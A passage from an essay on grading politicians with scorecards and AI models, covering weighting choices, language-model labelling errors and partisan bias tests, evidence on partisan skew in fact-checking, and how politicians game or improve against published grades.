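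Interest-group scorecards work the same way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce bases 80% of its score on votes for "pro-growth, pro-business legislation", 10% on leadership and 10% on bipartisanship. A trade unionist can use this score by preferring members of Congress who do badly on it. She can't do the same with a grade that is supposed to be neutral, because she doesn't know whose preferences it reflects. The need for shortcuts is therefore a better argument for partisan scorecards than for neutral summary grades.

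Democracy indices and school grades are useful, which suggests that single-number summaries can work. The best-known academic democracy index comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, which pools many experts' answers to the same question. As Gara explains, it does this with a statistical model that estimates how reliable each expert is and where each one draws the line between categories. But for democracy itself, V-Dem publishes separate indices for electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. This largely fits Gallie's theory, which includes democracy among its examples.

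Most people accept a student's average mark, which combines different subjects, but the school announces the rules in advance and has authority over its students. In American states that grade whole schools from A to F, officials answer to voters for the formula. In an election, voters do the judging and can use any weights they like.

Publishing the weights behind a grade doesn't make them neutral. The Watchdog's *How We Grade Congress*, a page on a small accountability site, explains that consistent voting counts for 35% of a grade and consistent rhetoric for 20%, so that readers can decide whether the grading is fair. But a major contradiction between two positions costs a member 10 points, which could penalise him for changing his mind when the evidence changed. Someone who reads the page has no reason to feel misled, but most people who see a letter grade in a news story or a campaign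 leaflet will never see the formula. A publisher that discloses its weights can therefore still be accused of taking a side, and whether it misleads readers depends on how prominently it explains whose values the weights express. "Our grade for members who work across party lines, with bills counting more than words" would be an honest description, unlike "non-ideological".

### How the choice of model changes the result

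The choice of model and the wording of its instructions can also change a grade, and their effects are harder to see than weights in a formula. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead researchers to false conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as classifying sentences from British manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Using 18 models and several wordings per task, they produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as "Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones", and compared the results with those from human labels.

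They use the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, even if the researcher acted in good faith. The main measure gives equal importance to cases with and without a real difference:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion is (0.263 + 0.317 + 0.043) / 2, or about 31%, compared with about 62% for choosing conclusions at random. No model did better than GPT-4o. For some models, the risk was 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for classifying ideology.

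Deliberately choosing models and prompts to get a particular result could distort the findings much more. With those in the study, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed a real difference in 68.3% of cases. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible for 69.7%. A partisan publisher could try a few models, keep the one that made the other party look worse, and truthfully say that it had used a leading model and applied the same instructions to everyone.

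These figures probably overstate the risk for the most extreme legislators. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance in either direction, and errors were most common close to that threshold. The newest models may also do better than the ones in the study. But ranking two legislators means comparing how often something occurs in two sets of texts, and the study found errors in this kind of comparison. GPT-4o is also the model Jacob and colleagues used to classify congressional speech. High accuracy gave little protection against wrong conclusions, since the risk was above 50% on some tasks with an F1 above 0.93.

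More careful prompts didn't help much. Differences in prompt detail and in whether prompts included examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Human labels helped more. Conclusions based on only 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for simple mixtures of human and model labels. But small samples miss many real differences, and collecting 100 human labels for each of the 535 members of Congress would require 53,500 labels.

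Other studies give a more mixed picture of models' stability. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on Dutch and Norwegian motions, using different wordings of the question. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The language of the question can matter more. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss votes to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only half the time. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages and found that language affected political neutrality about three times as much as the choice of model did. These studies tested the models' own positions, not their grades of politicians, but they suggest that grading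 a multilingual parliament on one scale could produce grades that vary with the language used.

Written definitions also change scores, but they can make a scale clearer. When Gara added definitions to a 21-point scale, scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and the typical gap between two raters fell from 2.81 points to 2.50. Gara's nine models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. But Gara stresses that models trained on similar data can share a bias, which no measure of agreement between them would detect.

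An unstable judgment does the most damage when many grades depend on it. On PoliScore, legislators inherit the grades of the bills they support. If a different model or a new source of information moved a bill from B to F, the scores of all its supporters would fall, even though none of them had done anything new.

### Alternatives and their costs

Publishing separate scores is the simplest alternative. Readers could see that Marlow scores 90 on truth and 50 on civility, and apply their own weights. Bridge Grades has moved in this direction. It acknowledged in its newsletter that the system may produce "false positives and false negatives", and promised a page for each legislator showing the components of the grade. The Bridge Grades Matrix plots members on two dimensions, one of them ideology. Separate scores require more work from readers, and some will combine them in ways the publisher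 didn't intend, as the journalists who averaged the Dignity Index scores did. Separate scores also don't settle the dispute within each quality, since someone still has to decide what counts as civility.

When graders quote a passage and explain its score, readers can dispute that particular judgment. The Dignity Index scorers did this when they gave McMullin's post about Lee a 3, so a reader who thought the score was unfair could see why they gave it. But few people will read hundreds of explained passages, so someone has to choose a few, and that choice can make a politician's speech look better or worse than it usually is.

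Ranges show how much a grade depends on choices that could have gone differently. If truth counts for between 40% and 60% of the grade, Marlow's grade runs from 66 to 74 and Finch's from 70 to 75. The ranges overlap, so neither senator is clearly ahead. A publisher could calculate a similar range by using several models and prompts. *A Model Judged 27,500 Congressional Speeches* (2026), from the AI-run website The Stochastic Parrot, made a related kind of disclosure. The site's model had scored Republicans three points lower than Democrats for their rhetorical appeals, and the site couldn't rule out bias, so it printed the ranking of orators with a warning about the gap. Many ranges will overlap, however, and a table in which most senators are tied is less useful to a voter and much less likely to make the news.

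Graders can also report how different groups of people would judge a passage. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment, based on the rater's labels for many other comments and some of the rater's characteristics. The user chooses the makeup of the jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many such juries from the dataset, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

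Suppose that 70% of conservatives and 20% of liberals would call a passage a personal attack. A jury of eight conservatives and four liberals would cast an average of 6.4 votes for "attack", a majority of the twelve. With six of each, the average would be 5.4, and the passage usually wouldn't be labeled an attack. So a publisher who reports only the verdict has chosen how much each group counts, just as if it had set the weights in a formula. Reporting the 70% and 20% separately avoids this choice and shows readers that the two groups see the passage differently. But predicting these percentages requires many ratings from every group, and readers may treat a group's average as the opinion of everyone in it.

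Disagreement between models can be informative too. Gara examined the cases on which the nine models differed most and found that about two-thirds of the disagreement came from differences in interpretation. In one kind of case, a party had overthrown a government and now ran the country. The models agreed on the facts, but some scored the party's attitude to the old order and others its attitude to the new one. Averaging the scores would have put the party in the middle, where no model had placed it.

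A publisher can also describe what politicians do without grading it. Brown University's Data Science Institute (2026) chose this approach for a library of AI legislation, partly because readers might misinterpret grades as taking sides. Its researchers assess each bill against a common framework so people can compare what the bills cover. The project's leader told Brown University (2026) that the team didn't aim to sort bills into good and bad. The team had assessed only about 100 bills by then. Descriptions are also less helpful than grades to a voter who has only a few minutes to decide.

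### When the number replaces the value

In "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe what happened after U.S. News & World Report began to rank American law schools. The ranking turned differences between schools, such as their missions and the students they served, into higher or lower positions on a single scale. Applicants, employers and deans used the ranks, so small gaps in the scores had real consequences and the schools grew more alike. Deans who thought the formula was foolish still had to manage their schools by it, because everyone else was using it.

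The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in people, which he calls value capture. Someone starts with a rich, somewhat vague value, such as health or learning, and enters a setting that offers a simple measure of it, such as a step count or a grade average. The measure is clear and easy to compare and communicate, and it gradually replaces the value in the person's thinking. Nguyen worries that people let whoever designed the measure decide what their values mean, when the designer needed something easy to count.

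For voters, the risk is that "bridger" comes to mean "senator with a high Bridge Score". The political journalist Chris Cillizza found the results fascinating because they surprised him. In *The data that changed how I see Congress*, he reports that Ted Cruz, for example, rated as more of a bridger than John Fetterman, a Democrat with a reputation for breaking with his party. A surprise like this can be useful if it leads a reader to look into it. She might discover that Cruz had sponsored more cross-party bills than she thought, and change her mind about him for a good reason. She might also decide that her own idea of bridging includes defying one's party on a difficult vote, which the formula doesn't count, and keep her opinion. But if she accepts that Cruz is the better bridger just because his score is higher, she has adopted the publisher's weights without considering them.

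## Partisan skew and partisan bias

A party whose members get worse grades than their opponents will usually accuse the grader of bias, but the grades alone can't show whether the accusation is right. Partisan skew is any difference between parties in how often they get bad grades, and it has four possible causes. One party's politicians may say more false or insulting things. The grader may check that party's statements more often, or choose its weakest ones. The model may make more mistakes about that party's statements, perhaps because it misreads phrases its members often use. Or the model may grade the same sentence more harshly because of the speaker's party.

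An AI checker shows partisan bias most clearly when it grades the same sentence more harshly for one party than for another. It is also biased if it chooses statements to check by party rather than by how much they matter or how doubtful they look. If one party's politicians make more false claims, the grades will be skewed against that party even if the checker is unbiased.

### Two parties and an even-handed grader

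Suppose Party A and Party B make 1,000 statements each, and 10% of A's and 20% of B's are false. A grader checks every statement. For both parties, it catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 200 |
| False statements flagged (80%) | 80 | 160 |
| True statements flagged (5%) | 45 | 40 |
| All flags | 125 | 200 |
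| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 20% |

The grader treated both parties alike, but each could cite a correct statistic as proof of bias against it. B could point out that it received 60% more flags than A. A could point out that more than a third of its flags were wrong, compared with a fifth of B's. B got more flags because it made more false statements. A larger share of A's flags were wrong because A made more true statements, so the grader had more chances to flag one by mistake and fewer false statements to catch.

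Removing either difference would require unequal treatment. To bring A's share of wrong flags down to 20%, the grader would have to flag only 20 of A's 900 true statements, or 2.2%, while still flagging 5% of B's. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017) that this conflict is general. If p is the share of a party's statements that are false, then:

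share of true statements wrongly flagged = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

Suppose 10% of party A's statements are false, and a grader has 64% precision (the share of flagged statements that are false) and 80% recall (the share of false statements it flags). The grader then wrongly flags (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.36 / 0.64) × 0.8, or 5%, of A's true statements. If the parties make false statements at different rates, an imperfect grader with the same precision and recall for both must wrongly flag a larger share of true statements from the party with the higher rate.

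So neither unequal totals nor unequal reliability proves bias. But the example assumes that somebody knows which statements are false, that the grader checks all of them, and that its error rates are the same for both parties. A party can reasonably dispute any of these assumptions. Suppose instead that only 10% of B's statements were false, the same as A's, but the model wrongly flagged 10% of B's true statements. B would receive 170 flags to A's 125, and more than half of B's would be wrong. B would still look worse to the public, although it was as accurate as A.

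Error rates could differ like this even if party had no direct effect on the model's verdicts. *PolBiX*, a study of six language models, used pairs of German claims that stated the same facts in words with different political connotations. Judgmental words affected the models' verdicts more than political leaning did. A party whose members favour such words could therefore get more wrong verdicts.

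### Evidence of unequal conduct

The best-known evidence that conduct differs between partisans comes from ordinary social media users. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a study he published in Nature with four co-authors. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group in the month before the election.

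To determine which sites were low-quality, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness, then collected ratings of the same sites from politically balanced groups of laypeople. Both sets of ratings produced the fourfold gap. According to the abstract quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, Trump supporters shared far more low-quality links even when only Republican laypeople did the rating, which makes it hard to attribute the result to liberal raters.

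The study has limits as evidence about graded speech. It rated whole websites, so an accurate article from a disreputable site counted as a low-quality link. The users were unusually political, and co-author David Rand cautioned that they don't represent Americans in general. The researchers also concluded that unequal suspensions don't show whether Twitter was biased, because a neutral policy against misinformation would have produced them too.

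Politicians show a similar gap. In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, the share of Republicans' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. These figures come from a second database of site ratings, which the researchers used to check a similar trend in their main one. But even in 2020–2022, nearly nine in ten of the Republicans' links led to other sites, so a politician's party is weak evidence of whether any particular link is bad.

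In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts using the judgments of volunteers rather than fact-checkers or academics. They analysed 218,382 Community Notes that volunteers proposed in English on X between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed, and used a language model when the evidence conflicted. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that attracted proposed notes. Of the 19,569 notes that X's algorithm rated helpful, 70% were on Republican posts. That share was highest for health, at 82%, and lowest for the economy, at 64%.

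The ratio of 2.3 combines two differences of about the same size. Republican posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to win approval (10.4% against 6.8%). The difference in proposals could reflect the volunteers' politics, since partisans tend to flag the other side's posts. The difference in approval is harder to explain that way, because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. If Democratic volunteers had been writing large numbers of weak notes about Republicans, those notes should have failed more often than notes about Democrats. Notes on Joe Biden's posts did fail at a high rate, with only 13 of 1,011 winning approval.

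Renault and colleagues also considered whether Republicans might post more on X. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024, Democrats wrote more than Republicans did, although the gap narrowed after Elon Musk bought the company. The study can't measure how many notes were never written. If most volunteers leaned left, they might have left more misleading posts by Democrats without notes. X's algorithm can reject bad notes about Republicans, but it can't add those missing notes, so the real difference in misleading posts could be smaller than 2.3 to 1.

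*@Grok Is This True?*, by the same three researchers, reports that people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of Perplexity. Yet users from both parties ask about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Republicans may do this because they see more posts by people they agree with, but hostility to the other side can't explain it.

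Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. This fits the findings from fact-checkers and volunteers, but it doesn't show whether those accounts post more inaccurate claims or the bots misjudge them more often. The bots agree with a professional fact-checker only a little more than half the time, so their mistakes could affect one party more than the other. They may also share a bias if their developers trained them on similar text.

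Users can request a Community Note, and volunteers then decide whether to write one. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 English posts that had each received at least five requests by May 2025. Volunteers wrote notes on more than half of them. They were more likely to write one when a Republican had written the post, and less likely when the post was political. They were also more likely to write notes on posts that GPT-4.1 rated as more misleading, which suggests that they responded to content. But this test of whether volunteers chose fairly works only if GPT-4.1 has no partisan bias itself.

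### How PolitiFact chooses

People choose which statements PolitiFact checks, and conservative critics have tallied those statements by party and rating. NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026) reports that PolitiFact rated 32 statements by Republican elected and appointed officials and 11 by Democratic ones in the first quarter of the year. It rated 22 of the Republican statements "mostly false" or worse, and none of the Democratic ones. *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (Graham, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in the first five months of 2025, when PolitiFact gave bad ratings to 85% of the 68 Republican statements it checked and 39% of the 23 Democratic ones.

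PolitiFact responds, in a passage Graham quotes, that its journalists try to choose claims from all sides "without keeping count". It says they more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. Graham calls "without keeping count" an obvious excuse, because anyone who did count would notice the imbalance.

Graham's own numbers give some support to the explanation about power. From January to late October 2021, when Biden was president for most of the period, PolitiFact checked him 34 times and Donald Trump 24 times. In the same months of 2025, it checked Trump 54 times. Trump also accounts for 17 of the 32 Republican checks in NewsBusters' count for early 2026. Without him, the totals are much closer, at 15 Republican checks and 11 Democratic ones. The ratings remain far apart, however, since 9 of the 15 Republican ratings were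 bad.

A preference for checking the party in power explains an older period less well. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) examined PolitiFact's output from January 2009 to January 2013, when Barack Obama was president. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats, although such a preference should have pushed the totals toward Democrats. The contest for the Republican presidential nomination in 2011 and 2012 probably explains part of the gap, because many Republicans were making national news at once.

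PolitiFact's interest in people who repeatedly mislead makes its share of "false" ratings a poor measure of a politician's honesty. Suppose two senators each make false statements 10% of the time. A journalist checks 50 doubtful-sounding claims by one of them and finds that 25 are false. She checks 50 random claims by the other and finds that 5 are false. The published rates are 50% and 10%, although every verdict is correct and the senators are equally honest. Looking for doubtful claims is still a sensible way to correct misinformation.

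To tell whether a gap in ratings comes from what politicians say or from which claims the checker picks, one needs a sampling frame, which is a list of every claim the checker could have chosen. The critics counted only what PolitiFact published. They can fairly say that its readers see far more bad ratings for Republicans, but not how many equally doubtful Democratic claims its journalists passed over. In a later count in Jewish World Review, covering May and June 2026, 8 of 16 checks of Democrats produced bad ratings, as did 15 of 18 checks of Republicans. The rise for Democrats from none of 11 to 8 of 16 is unlikely to be luck, so either their statements or PolitiFact's choices had probably changed. The columnist credits PolitiFact with correcting its course, but the counts don't show which of the two changed.

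*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) included every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 in its sample, whether or not PolitiFact had checked them. Most members had no checks, and 20% of members received 90% of the checks. Bernie Sanders had more than all the members from 22 states combined. After accounting for prominence, social media activity and the quality of the links a member shared, Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference that could easily be zero. Party leaders received about two more a year than other members.

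This is good evidence against the claim that PolitiFact checks members of Congress more often because they are Republicans. It doesn't cover presidents, so it leaves out the politician who dominates the critics' counts. It also counts checks per member, so it can't show which of a member's statements the journalists picked. Journalists could check both parties equally often and still choose the weakest claims from one of them. Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers record which statements they considered and why they rejected some, and also check randomly chosen members. Graders that classify every statement, as America's Political Pulse does, avoid much of this dispute.

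Andreottola and Louis-Sidois tried to infer PolitiFact's motives from its output with a model from game theory. In their data, 69% of the checked Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones were false, counting "half true" as false. They ask what kind of fact-checker would produce this. Write q for the chance that a party's statement is false and v for the value the fact-checker places on exposing a false one. A fact-checker who is willing to check either party must find both equally rewarding:

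v(Democrat) × q(Democrat) = v(Republican) × q(Republican)

If checking one party were more rewarding, a fact-checker would concentrate on it, and its politicians would become more careful until both parties were equally rewarding to check. A neutral fact-checker values every exposure equally, so he should find equal shares of false statements in both parties. The shares differ, so the economists who modelled this reject neutrality. The difference would fit a fact-checker who values exposing a Democrat about 23% more than exposing a Republican, because Democrats would then have more reason to be careful. In the economists' full model, the same figures fit either a mild bias in favour of Republicans or a strong bias in favour of Democrats, in which the fact-checker wants to confirm Democrats' true claims and expose Republicans' false ones.

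The result is a useful warning against inferring a fact-checker's motives from its totals. The case against neutrality is weaker because it assumes that politicians become more careful when a fact-checker concentrates on them. A politician who loses nothing from a "false" rating has no reason to change, so a neutral fact-checker can keep finding more falsehoods on his side than on the other.

### Attacks on whoever holds office

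Civility grades raise the same question about conduct. Jacob and colleagues found that Republicans in the 118th Congress made personal attacks at higher rates than Democrats in both chambers, although the vast majority of Republicans still prioritized policy. Members also differed widely within each party. Among Republicans, more conservative members made personal attacks more often, while the most left-wing Democrats did so less often than the typical Democrat.

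The targets of the attacks suggest that some of the party gap came from who was in power. Members attacked President Biden 8,546 times, Vice President Kamala Harris 2,958 times, and Trump, who held no office, 2,930 times. Opposition politicians have more reason to attack the president than members of the president's party do, and Jacob and colleagues say their figures may partly reflect this. Törnberg and Chueri likewise found that parties in government are less uncivil than parties in opposition.

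But power can't explain everything, since Republican senators were attacked more than Democratic ones even though Democrats controlled the Senate. A comparison with the 119th Congress would help, because Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers since January 2025. If Democrats now attack more than Republicans do, much of the earlier gap came from being in opposition. Until someone makes that comparison, a publisher's ranking of the parties by attacks in a single Congress partly reflects which party lost the last presidential election.

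The classifier's accuracy figures also combine the two parties, so they don't show whether it wrongly flags one party's harmless statements more often. Because attacks are so rare, even a small difference in that error rate could create a noticeable gap between the parties.

### Changing only the speaker

A party-swap test changes the speaker's stated party, keeps the words the same and compares the grades. Any consistent difference must come from the label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, ran such a test on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. They classified every statement without a party label and with each of four party labels, and repeated the task ten times.

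Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the chance that the models would read it as "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and attributing it to the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points. Attributing a statement to the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of a "negative" reading by 17.2 points. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect of the labels. The ten people who had coded the same statements in an earlier experiment also reacted to the Greens and Freedom Party labels, but the labels of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on them.

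Using a speaker's party to interpret an ambiguous sentence can be reasonable. If a politician says only that the government should "deal with" immigration, her party helps a listener guess what she means. A researcher studying what parties stand for may welcome that guess. It is harder to justify in a public grader, which would be judging her by what her colleagues usually say. When GPT-4o was given the Social Democrats' name, it changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, so it was using the party's reputation to fill gaps in the text.

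That reputation may also be a caricature. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place the American parties on policy scales and compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves. They describe exaggeration with a factor γ:

predicted Republican position = (1 + γ) × actual Republican position − γ × actual Democratic position

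Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. If γ is zero, the model predicts 5 for Republicans. If γ is 0.5, it predicts 6, which is one point further from the Democrats than the actual Republican average.

The models exaggerated in this way more than human respondents did when they guessed the parties' positions. Warning the models about the exaggeration reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

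Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no such pattern when they repeated their test on 200 Austrian statements about less divisive subjects. Party labels therefore seem to matter most on issues where the parties' positions are well known, and those issues often dominate campaigns. The models they tested are now old, and labelling a statement's attitude to immigration is a different task from judging its truth or civility. The experiment gives a grader's publisher good reason to test for the effect, but it does not establish how large the effect would be.

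### Speaker cues in fact-checking

Fact-checking models can often identify the speaker, as those tested by DeVerna and colleagues could, and could predict the verdict from the speaker's record. By NewsBusters' count, PolitiFact has rated 894 of Trump's 1,150 checked statements "mostly false" or worse. A model that put all his statements in that category without reading them would agree with PolitiFact's categorization 78% of the time. It would look fairly accurate while giving a bad rating to every true statement he made.

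Swapping the party labels on fact-checked claims would directly measure part of a model's partisan bias. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites a test by Lamasheva that did this with PolitiFact claims. The paper lists it among audits showing that a speaker's identity can shift a model's judgment, but does not report the size of the effect.

Their own experiment varied the speaker's job by attaching each of 800 claims that PolitiFact had rated to an invented social media user, who was a line cook or warehouse lead in some versions and an accountant or company vice president in others. In October 2026 they asked seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the claims were true. None of the models doubted claims more when the poster had a lower-status job. After a correction for testing seven models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a statistically significant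 difference. It was more lenient towards the lower-status posters by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale.

This is reassuring about class, but the models might still respond to party. When a profile said that two of the user's earlier posts had been rated false, all seven models rated the new claim as less credible, by 1.3 to 7 points in the six that used the 100-point scale. This effect could penalize politicians for being fact-checked more often. A senator whom fact-checkers examine often will collect more "false" ratings than an equally honest colleague whom they ignore, and a model with access to her record may then rate her next claim as less credible.

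AlDahoul and Zaki also found that training can create a bias against lower-status speakers. Two open models developed this bias after training with a published recipe called Tülu-3. One of them started from the same raw model as Meta's own version, which developed no such bias. The effect was less than one percentage point, but it means that finding no bias in one model doesn't rule it out in another, even one built from the same raw model.

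### A partisan direction inside a model

Hiding the speaker's name and party may not prevent partisan bias, because a model may recognise the party from the words. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Asked to name the author's party from a single tweet, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while processing a tweet. The probe found a direction in those numbers that, given one random tweet from each party, could identify the Republican's 94.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.945).

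Tam then changed the model's internal numbers along this direction while it was writing. Pushing one way made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, and pushing the other way produced a warning of a nightmare for taxpayers, a phrase the model attributed to a Republican congressman but Tam could not trace to him. Removing the partisan component didn't reliably make the text neutral, as the model still completed the sentence with a conservative objection.

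These results show that the model represents party and that the representation can influence what it writes, but not that it affects grades. Tam never asked the model to judge whether a statement was true or civil, and in ordinary use nobody pushes its internal numbers towards one party. A model can also recognise a trait without penalising anyone for it. In one of the models that AlDahoul and Zaki examined, training changed how the model used information about a poster's job. A probe could identify the job almost perfectly both before and after training, but the model went from slightly trusting lower-status posters to slightly doubting them.

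Tam's finding weakens one common safeguard, which is hiding the author's identity from the model. Törnberg and Chueri withheld the author's name, party and country from GPT-4.1 when it scored tweets for incivility, but the model may still infer the party from the vocabulary. Removing names is worthwhile, but a publisher who does it should still measure errors for each party.

### Matching the evidence to the complaint

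Each complaint about partisan treatment calls for different evidence:

| Complaint | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| "You check us more often" | A list of everything the grader could have checked, with each speaker's party |
| "You pick our weakest statements" | Grades for a random sample of each party's statements |
| "You get us wrong more often" | Error rates for each party, based on labels from people of both parties |
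| "You mark us down for our party" | A party-swap test with the grader's own model and instructions |

Error rates are hard to compare between parties. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of one party's true statements and 7% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a publisher would need about 2,200 true statements from each party. People would have to agree that all of them were true, and professional fact-checkers often disagree. A party-swap test is easier because it checks whether a statement's grade changes when the speaker's party is changed, so nobody needs to know the right grade.

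A test that swaps party labels needs suitable statements. "My party has never voted to raise taxes" may be true of one party and false of the other, so a model should change its verdict when the label changes. AlDahoul and Zaki left out first-person claims, and a publisher could do the same and also avoid other claims whose meaning depends on the speaker. The test should include divisive subjects, where Vallejo Vera and Driggers found an effect from party labels, and the publisher should repeat it whenever the model or the instructions change. A grader that passes could still select statements unfairly or make more mistakes about one party's way of speaking.

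## How politicians respond to being graded

A politician who gets a bad grade can improve what she says. If a fact-checker rates her unemployment figure "false", she can look up the right one. But other responses may be easier. She can replace the figure with a claim that nobody can check, such as "working families are hurting", or repeat the figure only at private dinners, where no grader will hear it. She can call the grader biased, as Utah's Republicans did with the Dignity Index, or advertise a better grade from someone else. She can also learn which wording the grader's model scores highly and use it. All of these are strategic adaptation, meaning any change a politician makes in her behaviour because of the grades, whether or not it improves her speech.

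Campaign professionals disagree about how much grades matter. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) quotes a presidential candidate's pollster who said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers," and a Republican media consultant who thought that fact-checkers had left less room for nonsense in campaign ads. Both may have been right about their own clients, because a presidential candidate is in the news every day, while one bad rating can make up much of a state legislator's press coverage.

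### Weighing the audience against the grade

A simple model shows when a politician will improve her speech and when she will only improve her grade. She chooses the speech with the highest payoff:

payoff = audience reward + w × grade − effort

The audience reward includes applause, coverage, donations and votes, and w is how much she values one more point on her grade. Suppose the grade is the percentage of her checkable claims that are true, as in truth-bot's headlines. The publisher wants her to make fewer false claims. The number of true claims correlates with that goal because politicians who care about accuracy tend to cite many correct facts, but making one more true claim doesn't reduce the number of false ones.

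Her usual speech contains six true claims and four false ones, and the false ones get the loudest applause. She has three options:

| Option | True claims | False claims | Grade | Audience reward | Effort | Payoff if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same speech | 6 | 4 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Add ten safe facts | 16 | 4 | 80 | 10 | 1 | 17 |
| Cut the false claims | 6 | 0 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

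She adds the ten facts. Her grade rises from 60 to 80, but the audience hears the same four false claims. If she cared less about the grade (w below 0.05), she would give her usual speech, and if she cared more (w above 0.15), she would cut the false claims. A moderately influential grade can therefore encourage padding where a more influential one would encourage honesty. The publisher could make padding less useful by printing the number of false claims next to the percentage, though this would make politicians who talk more look worse. Truth-bot helps by leaving out sentences it classifies as unimportant, but accurate figures on a relevant subject would still count.

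The padded speech illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can spend money or effort to change his features before Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

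Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, so he will make any change that gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury can allow for such changes if it knows what they cost. If parents are willing to buy up to 50 books to get a place, a school that wants families with 100 books can ask for 150. That keeps out families who started with 50, but families who started with 100 now have to buy books they don't need. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure. For costs in general, finding such a rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

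Graders can also rely on features that are hard to fake, such as the cross-party bills that count most in Bridge Grades. A senator can raise her count of bipartisan statements much more easily than she can get a cosponsor from the other party, which takes more than a change of wording.

In Hardt and colleagues' game, every change Contestant makes is manipulation, because Jury is trying to judge him as he was before the change. But politicians can also really change. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response that changes the quality the grader is trying to measure, and gaming as one that changes only the prediction. In the example, cutting the false claims is improvement and adding safe facts is gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows both in one model, where the classifier partly determines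 which changes count as manipulation.

Whether a politician has improved her civility or gamed the grade depends on what the publisher claims to measure. A senator who despises her colleagues but stops insulting them to protect her grade has improved her speech. Her grade is correct if the publisher says only that she makes few personal attacks, but she has gamed it if the publisher says that she respects her opponents.

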